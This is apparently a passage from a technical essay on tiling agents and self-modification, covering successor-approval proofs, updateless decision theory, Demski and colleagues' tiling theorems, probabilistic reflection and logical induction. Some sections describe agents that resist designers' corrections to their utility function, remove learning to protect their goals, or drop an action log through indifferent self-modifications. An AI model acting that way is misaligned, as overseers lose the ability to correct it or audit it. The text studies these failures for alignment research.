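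The successor of a parent that chooses perfectly also chooses perfectly in the situations that the agents reach, but the successor of a parent that chooses within 0.01 of the best may do worse than that. Designers could ask each parent to show that its successor will choose within 0.01 of the best, measured from the successor's first step, and will apply the same test to the next agent. Together, these two conditions would be an inductive invariant. But a parent that chooses imperfectly might not apply the test reliably, and to prove that its successor will apply it reliably, the parent has to trust the successor's reasoning.

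People who care about the future as little as the discount factor implies have no reason to worry, since by their standards the total loss is at most 0.01. The problem arises when designers use discounting for convenience, perhaps because planning for the distant future takes too much computing. Tětek and colleagues also stress that they describe a worst case. An imperfect agent need not deteriorate this fast, or at all, and their model doesn't let people correct the agent as it runs.

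The paper also corrects a detail in the earlier theorem, which it says holds only "almost surely", meaning except in events of probability zero. The correction makes no difference if every observation has positive probability, as both papers assume in their definitions. Every finite history the agents can reach then has positive probability too, so there are no exceptions.

### Switching to a better program

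An agent that maximises has to compare every program it could switch to, which no real search can do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff contrasted maximising with two less demanding rules. A satisficing agent takes any option that is good enough. One example is the agent that accepts any successor it can prove will achieve G, which collects barnacles because successors with and without them are equally acceptable to it. A "meliorizing" agent switches to a new program if that program is better than its current one. Gödel machines and suggester-verifier agents follow rules of this kind.

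An agent that follows the rule "switch if the new program is better" can permanently lose its present values. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth in an hour and the agent's present program is too slow to deflect it. The agent finds a program that would deflect the asteroid and then spend the rest of its existence turning the Earth's forests into paperclips. By the agent's present values, losing the forests is better than losing everything, so it switches. With ten more minutes of searching, it might have found a program that deflects the asteroid and leaves the forests alone. After the switch it will not go back, because its goal is now to make paperclips.

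Schmidhuber's argument about Gödel machines gives a partial answer. In it, the value of not switching includes the value of any better programs the agent may still find, so an agent that reasons this way will wait if it expects to find one in time. But this requires the agent to predict the results of its own search, which it often cannot do. And if it can prove that it will not find a better program within the hour, it should switch by its own standards, and its successor will still have the wrong values.

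The induction therefore guarantees less than the rule suggests. It shows only that the whole future will be at least as good, by the first agent's values, as what would have happened without the switch. This guarantee is strong if the alternative is an ordinary day, but very weak if it is a disaster such as an asteroid strike.

Designers could require every successor to keep the same utility function. The agent would then reject the paperclip program, and if it found no alternative in time, the asteroid would hit. In an emergency like this, an agent cannot both keep its values and do what is best according to them, so the designers have to choose which it will do.

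### When the first agent has bad values

The theorem about realistic agents holds whether or not the first utility function is good. If version 0's goal is to open the safe, the same induction shows that every later version will pursue that goal as competently as version 0 would. Everitt and colleagues concede that safety against self-modification is little comfort if the original utility function is bad.

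Bad values are also harder to correct in an agent that preserves its values well. If the designers try to fix a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist, for the same reason that the chess robot resists checkers. The designers also can't always rely on the agent to learn better values over time. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn if learning would change its utility function. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility, and so keep mistaken beliefs about the world.

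Letting goals change would not solve this. Goertzel's moderated goal evolution would let a line of agents move away from a bad starting point, but it limits only the speed of change, so good goals could turn bad just as fast. Designers who want later versions to accept corrections have to build that willingness into version 0, in a form that version 0 has no reason to remove.

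## Decision rules that do not recommend their own replacement

An agent can also have a reason to replace its decision rule, the part that turns its beliefs and goals into actions. Once it replaces the rule, proofs about agents with the old rule no longer apply to it. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it never prefers to replace it.

This property allows a different inductive step. In the earlier inductions, the parent had to prove that its successor would be safe. Here, the designers prove that an agent using rule D, judging by D's own standard, never prefers to switch to another rule. If agents switch only when they prefer to, every successor will also use D.

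Demski and colleagues describe this as a kind of trust. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other. The definition depends on which modifications are available. It also applies between people and machines. For example, an AI that trusts people in this sense would not prefer to interfere when they decide to switch it off.

### Newcomb's problem

Causal decision theory (CDT), the best-known rule for rational choice, fails this test. An agent that follows CDT picks the action whose effects it expects to be best. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers such an agent two boxes. A clear box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and its predictions are right 99% of the time.

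The CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is in them, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on a book about decision theory, bases this argument on the general principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it makes you worse off than some identifiable alternative.

Now suppose the agent hears about the game a day before the predictor studies it, and can rewrite itself in the meantime, which would affect the prediction. If the agent keeps its rule, it has a 1% chance of $1 million plus a certain $1,000, for an expected $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take only the closed box, it has a 99% chance of $1 million, for an expected $990,000, so by CDT's own standard it should stop using CDT.

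However, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to take a single box only when the prediction is based on its code after the rewrite. If the predictor had studied the agent before the agent heard about the game, a rewrite could no longer affect the prediction, so CDT would give the agent no reason to change.

Defenders of taking both boxes reply that one-boxers end up richer only because the predictor rewards irrational choices. That may be a good answer for somebody facing the boxes, but it doesn't help designers who want an induction proof, because the CDT agent will replace its decision rule whether or not the predictor is reasonable.

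### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. It can respond differently to different observations, but it always weighs outcomes by its prior, the probabilities it started with.

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). The version here uses the smaller sums from Demski and colleagues. Omega, an honest being that predicts perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the $10.

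A CDT agent refuses, because paying now only loses it $10. So does an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which picks the action that would be the best news. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

If the CDT and EDT agents had known about the deal before the toss, they would have wanted to commit to paying. Nesov suggests that a person could do this by signing a contract that makes refusing cost more than paying. An agent that can rewrite itself could change its decision rule instead. A UDT agent doesn't need a contract or a new rule, because it already acts as it would have committed to act.

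One commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival called No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused to pay Omega. Another commenter worked out the best policy for someone who doesn't know which of the two will turn up. Suppose No-mega also gives $100 and turns up with probability p. Paying is then worth $45 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $100 × p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. A UDT agent still uses this calculation after it has met Omega and can rule out No-mega.

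A lot therefore depends on the prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn", and describes attempts to let some probabilities change. But UDT agents still use some evidence. In another example from Demski and colleagues, the coin has an unknown bias, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent uses them to estimate the bias, and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores them and pays.

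An updateless agent still needs someone to supply its prior. In the later essay *Coherent Care*, Demski defends updatelessness but counts this requirement as a drawback, because CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs. The drawback seems to Demski especially serious when agents may come to describe the world in new terms, a case that matters for trust between people and AIs.

### Choosing one response or a whole policy

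Dai's first version of the theory, now called UDT 1.0, picks the best response to the current observation and treats the agent's responses to other observations as uncertain facts. In 2010 Dai proposed UDT 1.1, which picks the best policy (a response to every possible observation) and then follows it.

Demski and colleagues show the difference with a game. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

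A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent may do worse. Suppose that, when choosing in the second round, it assigns probability q to pressing green in the first. If it treats the two presses as independent, green is worth $10 × q and red is worth $5 × (1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is below 1/3. If its prior gives green the same probability, below 1/3, in both rounds, it presses red twice and gets $5.

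This agent has a reason to modify itself. Suppose that in the first round it could press green and also rewire itself to press green in the second. It would expect $10 from doing so and at most $5 from just pressing red. UDT 1.0 is therefore not reflectively consistent in this game.

### Fairness and the effective policy

*Understanding Trust*, the 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues, gives the first tiling theorems for UDT that its authors know of. They present the results as mathematical sketches.

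In their model, some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to give particular responses to particular observations. Each self-modifying action has an ordinary twin that looks the same from outside. For example, if a robot can change its circuits with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to do so.

The effective policy is what the agent ends up doing. To find it, we replace each self-modifying action with its twin, write the forced responses into the policy, and repeat until no self-modifying actions remain. In the button game, the policy "press green and rewire, then press red" has the effective policy "press green, then press green". Demski and colleagues assume that this process always produces exactly one policy, which excludes endless loops of modifications and modifications whose result depends on the order we apply them in.

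The first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The environment may reward or punish what an agent does, but not how it chooses to do it. For example, it is fair to punish agents for walking east, because they could walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Every tiling theorem seems to need some assumption like this, since otherwise an environment could reward agents for abandoning whatever decision rule they have.

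Policy Fairness also removes an ordinary reason for self-improvement. A rewrite that makes the agent twice as fast but leaves all its responses the same doesn't change the effective policy, so it has no value in this model. The theorems cover whether an agent would keep its decision rule, but not the gains that make self-modification attractive in practice.

### Two theorems that assume too much

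Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1. Under Policy Fairness, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

In the proof, the effective policy of any self-modifying policy contains no self-modifications, so it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy thus has an equally good alternative without self-modifications.

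Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses every response at once, so no decision has to rely on another. They don't think anyone could build a powerful agent this way, since a realistic agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. The theorem also avoids the Vingean principle that an agent should trust its later choices without predicting them.

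Theorem 2 is a similar result for UDT 1.0, but it needs a second assumption, Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if an alternative policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of the alternative's responses also looks at least as good as the actual response when the agent judges them separately. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but each green press looks worse by itself.

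Suppose that at some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to that observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying action. But this response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the supposition.

The proof is valid, but the agent's trust in itself comes almost entirely from the Policy Coordination assumption. Demski and colleagues call it "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it amounts to the agent believing its own decisions are good. They wanted the agent to reach that belief by reasoning about how it makes decisions.

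### Trusting a choice before knowing what it is

Theorem 3 comes closer to this. Its conclusion is that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, and it rests on five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to some other observation. The response it forces is not itself self-modifying.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its ordinary twin, given that the agent's policy already contains the forced response.
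- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent can leave one of two responses to a procedure that finds the best pair of responses, and expect to do at least as well as if it had picked the best pair itself. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it may not know which action the rule will pick.

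Suppose the agent is facing observation o and considers a self-modifying action m, which would force response b to another observation, o′. The proof compares m with the ordinary actions:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth the same as its twin at o combined with b at o′.
2. This combination is worth no more than the best pair of responses to o and o′, where the response to o is an ordinary action.
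3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if it picks a suitable ordinary action now and later gives "whichever response belongs to the best pair".
4. By Action Coordination, this later response is the same as "whichever response looks best by itself".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to choose its later response that way, so it doesn't have to arrange anything.
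6. So some ordinary action at o is worth at least as much as m.

The agent relies on a description of how it will choose at o′ and never works out what it will do there, as the Vingean principle requires. But Faith in Joint Argmax is still a strong assumption, because the agent must estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the principle. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which ordinary probability theory doesn't easily provide.

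### Chains of modifications

Theorem 3 does not cover a line of agents that choose their own successors, because it assumes Limited Self-Modification. A new successor will usually differ from its parent in many responses, and one of those responses may be to build another successor. Replacing the agent's utility function could also change many responses at once.

The restriction matters because an agent may want several changes together without wanting any one of them on its own. Suppose the button game has three rounds, with $10 for three green presses and $5 for three red ones, and the agent expects to press red every time. In the first round, it gains nothing by pressing green and rewiring one later press, since the other would still be red. If it can rewire both, it can press green now and get $10 instead of $5.

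Theorem 1 allows one modification to force another, as long as the effective policy exists, but only for an agent that has planned every response in advance. Theorem 3 does not require a complete plan, but it also does not allow these chains of modifications. An induction over chosen successors needs a result that allows the chains without requiring a complete plan.

Demski and colleagues think it should be possible to relax Limited Self-Modification considerably. They expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good. A permanent change affects infinitely many responses, directly or through an endless chain of further modifications, and at any time the agent has seen the results of only finitely many. If a chess program permanently changes its style and wins its next thousand games, the change may still make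 it lose every game after that.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result*, posted in May 2025, covers infinite sequences of successors for programs that act on proofs. In the chocolate problem, Payor's program can accept itself because a program has the required property, H, if it takes the chocolate and H is provable for every program Y it accepts (□H(Y)). Payor's program also accepts the program that requires a proof that its successor is a winner, and every successor that program accepts.

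The definition of H refers to itself, but Löb's theorem implies that any two properties that fit it are provably equivalent. A commenter noticed this after first worrying that infinitely many properties might fit, and that programs using different ones would not trust each other. Suppose H and H′ both fit the definition. If the theory proves that they are equivalent, then □H(Y) and □H′(Y) are equivalent, and so H and H′ are equivalent. The theory can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that H and H′ are equivalent.

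Payor's step has no limit on how much a successor may differ from its parent or on how long the line of successors may be. Another forum user had proposed the idea 13 years before Payor. But the step is closely tailored to the problem, and Payor calls it brittle. It works because the successor will search for a proof exactly where the parent's argument needs one, and an agent that compares expected utilities has no such search to rely on.

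### Changes that make no difference to the agent

All three theorems allow the agent to make changes to which it is indifferent, because "not strictly preferred" means only that some ordinary option is at least as good. If the agent will press green in the second round anyway, rewiring itself to press green is worth as much as leaving its wiring alone, and the theorems don't determine which it will do.

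An agent that breaks ties at random will probably modify itself eventually. If at each step it has a 1% chance of making a change it is indifferent to, the chance that it has made none after 1,000 steps is about 0.004%. These changes don't lower expected utility under the agent's own prior and utility function. They can still remove something its designers care about, such as a log of its actions that has no effect on its utility. They can also alter how it responds in situations that its prior assigns zero probability, which can arise if the prior is wrong.

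Designers could add a rule that the agent chooses the ordinary action whenever there is a tie. Where the theorems' assumptions hold, such an agent would never modify itself, so it would also keep the tie-breaking rule. But if the agent even slightly overestimates the value of a modification, there is no longer a tie, and it will prefer the modification.

### Versions that allow for error

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up to Theorem 3, deals with errors of this kind. It first relaxes Faith in Joint Argmax to let the agent undervalue its later choice by up to ε. The same proof then shows that no self-modifying action looks more than ε better than the best ordinary one, and the error does not grow in the later steps.

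The follow-up then considers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and learns the value of each combination of responses. Under further assumptions, including fixed average payoffs and occasional exploration, the agent's average preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero. The exploration is safe in one important respect, because the agent can learn what an irreversible modification is worth without carrying it out. It can take the ordinary twin, give the response that the modification would have forced, and observe the result.

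Proving that an average shrinks to zero is weaker than proving an inductive step. Suppose the agent strongly prefers to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and never in between. This happens in 1,000 of the first million rounds, or 0.1% of the time, and the average goes to zero as the rounds continue. But the agent never stops having occasions to modify itself. If it can permanently change its decision rule on even one of them, the guarantee is lost for all later rounds.

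In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes another improvement, which Demski considers incremental. The original theorems treated self-modifying actions as a separate class, with known effects that never fail. In a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), the agent gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Designers then no longer have to separate actions that change the agent from those that change the world. Having to do so was the weak point of the split acceptance rule.

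*Tiling Without Omniscience* keeps Limited Self-Modification and lists weakening it as an open question. Weakening it is difficult because the proof uses a single set of beliefs to value both the agent's present action and its later ones. A successor that did its own learning would have a second set, which the parent would need some reason to trust. An earlier forum post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, models the whole line of successors directly, with each program producing an action and the next program. Its author warned that the proof might have serious problems. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of the research mentoring programme MATS, reports that Demski has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority than modelling trust between agents that update their beliefs.

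## Trust between agents that reason with probabilities

An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need a proof before it acts, so Löb's theorem may not prevent it from trusting its successor. In line 4 of A1's argument, the parent had to prove "if the successor's theory proves b → G, then b → G". A parent with degrees of belief might only need to believe that b → G is at least about 99% likely when the successor is at least 99% sure of it.

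Replacing proof with probability removes the contradiction that Löb's theorem produces, but it doesn't establish trust between agents. It also introduces a difficulty that proofs don't have, because new information can reverse a merely probable conclusion.

### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

The logician Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent theory of the kind considered here can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in this theorem, found by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. A system that assigns probabilities to sentences can have beliefs about those probabilities, as long as the beliefs are not exact.

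Let P(φ) be the probability that the system assigns to φ. The system's language also has a symbol for P, so it can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. The reflection principle is that, for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

For example, if the system gives φ a probability of 0.62, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and between 0.6199 and 0.6201. But the principle doesn't make the system certain that the probability is exactly 0.62.

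*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's forum post about the result, tests the principle on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call this sentence S. There are three cases:

- If P(S) is below 30%, the system is certain that it is below 30%. That is what S claims, so P(S) is 100%, which is a contradiction.
- If P(S) is above 30%, the system is certain of that too. So it is certain that S is false, and P(S) is 0, which is again a contradiction.
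- If P(S) is exactly 30%, the principle makes the system certain only that P(S) is within any given distance of 30%. It can still give a 30% chance to being a tiny bit below and a 70% chance to not being below.

The third case is consistent because a 30% chance of being below 30% is exactly the probability S should get. If the system knew its probability exactly, it would know that S was false and the contradiction would return, so the method needs the small error.

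To show that a suitable P exists, Christiano and his co-authors matched each possible assignment of probabilities with the assignments that would describe it correctly. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one assignment describes itself correctly, but it doesn't provide a way to compute that assignment. Yudkowsky noted this at the time and added that nobody had yet worked through how a self-modifying agent would use the system.

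### Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The natural version of the theorem would be that if the system is certain of "if P(φ) is at least 90%, then φ", then it is certain of φ.

Taking φ to be 0 = 1 refutes this. The system gives 0 = 1 a probability of 0, so by the reflection principle it is certain that this probability is below 90%. It is therefore also certain of the statement "if P(0 = 1) is at least 90%, then 0 = 1", which is trivially true because its first half is false. But it isn't certain that 0 = 1. The same argument fails for a theory such as PA, which would first have to prove that it does not prove 0 = 1.

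The usual proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at fact (c), that whatever T proves, it provably proves. The corresponding fact about probabilities is slightly weaker. If P(φ) is at least 90%, the system can be certain only that P(φ) is above some number short of 90%, such as 89.99%. Now let L be equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 90%, then φ". Because of the weaker fact, the proof gets only as far as "if P(L) is at least 90.01%, then φ". That is weaker than L because it leaves out the cases between 90% and 90.01%, so the proof never reaches L, even though this gap can be made as small as we like, short of zero.

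Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with the observation but note that he did not go on to prove a tiling result. Because Löb's theorem fails, a certain kind of trust no longer leads to a contradiction, but an agent could still lack that trust, or have it and be wrong.

### Waiting forever with 90% confidence

Fallenstein found that the 2013 system suffers from a form of the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves it to its successor to press a button. MIRI announced a short technical report on this result, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, in May 2014.

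For example, suppose there is one agent at each step, and each can look up the system's probabilities. The agent at step t waits if the system gives at least a 90% probability to Bₜ, the sentence "someone presses the button after step t". Otherwise it presses the button. The system knows this rule. Now suppose P(Bₜ) is below 90% for some t.

1. Any press after step t + 1 is also a press after step t, so P(Bₜ₊₁) is below 90% too.
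2. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(Bₜ₊₁) is below 90%.
3. By the agents' rule, the system is therefore certain that the agent at step t + 1 will press.
4. So P(Bₜ) is 100%, which contradicts the assumption.

P(Bₜ) is therefore at least 90% for every t. Each agent looks up this number and waits, so nobody presses the button. If the probabilities are strictly above 90%, the system also assigns probability 1 to each particular agent waiting, even though it assigns at least 90% to some agent pressing the button.

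None of this violates the laws of probability for finitely many sentences. As with Herreshoff's theories, consistency is not enough to prevent endless waiting.

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found that the system can also go wrong on a single choice. Let S′ be the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 10%", so that P(S′) is 10%. Action A pays $10 if S′ is false and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is $9. Action B pays $5. Suppose the agent values each action by the payoff it would expect if it learned that it was taking that action. The reflection principle allows it to be almost certain that it will take B, and to believe that if it took A, S′ would more likely be true than false. It then values A at less than $5 and takes B. Because it never takes A, it never finds out that this belief was mistaken.

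Another participant had run into similar problems and doubted that a stronger principle would easily fix them. To value A properly, the agent has to imagine a world in which it takes A. If its beliefs about itself also had to be accurate in that world, A would have to be the better choice there, but it isn't if the agent prefers B. So an agent can know its own probabilities almost perfectly and still misjudge the actions it doesn't take, which include most of the successors it could build.

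### When the proposal is itself evidence

A proof stays valid whatever the agent learns later. If T proves that an action keeps the safe shut, T with more axioms still proves it. Probabilities can change with new information, so an action that looks good on average may look bad to someone who knows more.

The 2013 paper on tiling agents uses a coin flip to show how this affects a parent's argument. An action pays $50 if the coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, for an average of (50 + 10)/2 = $30 (the paper prints $25). The successor accepts any proposed action it expects to pay at least $20, so it accepts this one. The parent would like to conclude that the successor will earn at least $20 on average whenever it acts.

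Now suppose the component that proposes actions has already seen the coin, and proposes this action only when the coin has landed tails. The successor calculates correctly given what it knows, but it earns $10 every time.

The suggester in a proof-based agent could be as cunning as it liked, because a valid proof is equally good whoever finds it. Here, the fact that someone proposed the action is evidence about the coin, and the successor ignored it. If the successor took that evidence into account, it would need to know how the component picks its proposals. Suppose the component always proposes the action on tails and does so on heads with probability h. The average payoff of a proposal is then

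(10 + 50h)/(1 + h),

which reaches $20 only if h is at least 1/3. So the parent has to establish something about the component's habits, although the verifier was there precisely so that nobody had to trust the component.

Designers could insist that the component see only what the verifier sees. That works when the unknown is a coin toss, but not when it is the result of a calculation, such as whether some far-off digit of π is odd. Both parts of the agent have the same information about π, in a sense, because anybody can calculate it. But a component that has spent longer on the calculation may know the answer while the verifier still has to treat odd and even as equally likely. Self-improvement is supposed to produce successors that calculate faster and further than their parents, so designers can't ignore this case.

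### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. If φ is a true statement about a digit of π, then φ follows from arithmetic, and the laws of probability require anyone who is certain of arithmetic to be certain of φ. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners who are still working out what follows from their beliefs.

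"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices from which no fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is fast if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

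For example, suppose the prices for "this program will output 0" and "this program will output 1" are both 60 cents. At most one of these statements can be true. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. If the market kept making this mistake with one program after another, the trader's profits would grow without limit. So a logical inductor must eventually stop making it, even for programs that are too slow for anyone to run, though it may lose a few dollars before then.

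Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this standard, which Christiano's system lacked. They also derived many results about what such a reasoner comes to believe, a few of which concern trust.

A logical inductor that works with PA comes to trust PA, within limits. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The same holds for stronger theories such as ZFC, if they are consistent. An agent could therefore conclude that its successor's next billion lines of proof will almost certainly contain no contradiction, although PA can't prove its own consistency. The inductor's probability that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, settles strictly between 0 and 1.

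It also handles sentences about its own prices. For each n, take the sentence "this sentence's price on day n is below 30%". The prices of these sentences approach 30%, because traders would buy at any lower price, where the sentence would be true, and sell at any higher one. The price ends up so close to 30% that no fast trader can tell which side of 30% it will be on.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish trust in PA from the inductor's trust in itself. A parent needs this self-trust if its successor will reason in the same way.

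### The self-trust theorem

A natural condition for trusting your later self fails for some self-referential sentences. The condition is that, given that you will later assign φ a probability above p, φ has a probability of at least p now. Let S be "on a certain later day, you give S a probability of at most 30%". If you learn that your probability for S on that day will be above 30%, you know that S is false, even though your later self will be more than 30% sure of it.

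The theorem avoids this with a soft threshold. Let q be the probability that the inductor will assign to φ on some later day, and let w be a weight that depends on q. The weight is 0 if q is at most p. It rises steadily as q goes from p to p + δ, where δ is a small positive number, and it is 1 from then on. Write 1(φ) for the number that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n. Then

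Eₙ(1(φ) · w) ≥ p · Eₙ(w), up to an error that goes to 0 as n grows.

This means the inductor now expects φ to be true in at least about a fraction p of the futures in which it becomes more than p confident of φ, with each future weighted by how clearly its confidence passes p. The sentence S is no longer a problem, because its later price will be very close to 30%. The weight is therefore close to 0, and the theorem requires almost nothing.

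Let φ be "this rewrite is safe", with p = 90% and δ = 1%. Suppose the inductor now assigns a 50% chance to becoming at least 91% sure of φ after further thought, and a 50% chance to ending up at 90% or below. Then Eₙ(w) is 0.5, and the chance that the rewrite is safe and the inductor becomes at least 91% sure of it must be at least about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So the inductor can leave the decision to its later self and expect a "safe" verdict to be right at least about nine times in ten. It can do this without knowing what its later self will be thinking, which is what the Vingean principle requires. This is line 4 with probabilities in place of proofs, and an agent can have this kind of trust in its own way of reasoning.

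### From later beliefs to a line of successors

The theorem holds only in the limit, which is a serious restriction for an induction because an inductive step has to hold for the parent that is about to build a successor today. The error goes to 0 over time, but the theorem sets no bound on it for day 100 or day 1,000,000. If we replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of days. Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything.

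The theorem also applies only to sequences of sentences that a fast program can write out. For example, if no fast method can predict whether the 10ⁿth digit of π is odd, the inductor's probabilities for "the 10ⁿth digit of π is odd" settle near 50%, which is right for the sequence as a whole. But a component with far more computing time could pick out only the cases where the digit is even. The inductor may then give about 50% to sentences that are all false, and the theorem doesn't apply because no fast program could have produced that selection. The inductor can learn the right odds for "the digit that this component picks on day n is odd", since that sentence is easy to write. But this may take a long time, and the inductor would have to learn new odds for a new component that picks digits differently.

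A bigger gap lies between beliefs and actions. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions, but an agent has to compare whole sequences of actions to approve a line of successors. Suppose the agent argues that it can trust its choice one step ahead, and therefore two steps ahead, and so on. Each further step relies on another approximate equality that becomes accurate only after some number of days. For any fixed number of steps, say ten, the agent can wait until all ten equalities are accurate. Under strong assumptions about the environment, one can prove in this way that, for a fixed number of steps, a logical inductor comes to prefer its own choices to those of any simple fixed rule.

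The argument fails for a horizon that keeps growing. Suppose the kth equality becomes accurate only on day 2k, and on day n the agent wants to trust itself for the next n steps. Only the first 50 equalities are accurate on day 100, and only the first 500 on day 1,000. Every equality eventually becomes accurate, but the agent can never rely on all the ones it needs at the time.

The theorem also does not cover a successor with a different design, because the later beliefs it describes belong to the same inductor after it has processed more of the same stream of theorems. If a successor has thrown away some of its parent's information, the parent has no general reason to defer to it, and may have good reason not to.

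### Putting logical induction into a decision rule

The theorems on updateless agents required the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues mention Christiano's system as a way to make this rigorous, but it isn't computable, so they prefer to start from logical induction, though they list several problems with doing that.

One open problem is that an updateless agent relies on its prior, and a logical inductor's starting beliefs are terrible. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated on what it has since worked out whenever that helps it, but they don't yet know how to make it do so. It isn't even obvious what should count as an observation when the agent learns something just by thinking.

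Demski and colleagues propose to treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation. But on any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of those probabilities would be longer than any of those sentences. So the agent has no opinion about how likely it is to end up with its current beliefs. Sam Eisenstat devised a modified version, Bayesian Logical Induction, which puts extra conditions on beliefs about such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions will be enough for a tiling theorem. An earlier attempt at an updateless decision rule, with Martín Soto, did not produce such a theorem.

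Later work, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extends self-prediction to agents that learn in each other's company. It proves that "reflective universal inductors" exist, constructing them as a weighted mixture of all programs of a certain kind, where each program may consult an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. An agent of this kind can include the world that contains it among its hypotheses, which ordinary universal predictors can't do, and this is useful for modelling a successor. But the button example shows that predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong about what a line of agents will do, so the existence of these predictors doesn't by itself justify a parent in building a successor.

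*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still uses the 2016 framework for cases where an agent has to deal with an unfamiliar program before it has found any proof about it. The agent could use the price of "this program will cooperate" as its confidence in that statement, and adjust it while searching for a proof. This use seems more promising to me than self-approval, because a mistake about one encounter doesn't pass to every later generation.

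### Heuristic arguments

A logical inductor learns mostly from track records, whereas mathematicians often have a reason to expect a statement to be true long before they can prove it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to make such reasons precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A parent that could accept a good argument of this kind in place of a proof would have far more successors to choose from.

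The main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", we can provisionally multiply the two probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² pairs. For N = 1,000,000 that is about 5,200. Taking account of the known connections raises the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, and people find this persuasive without a proof.

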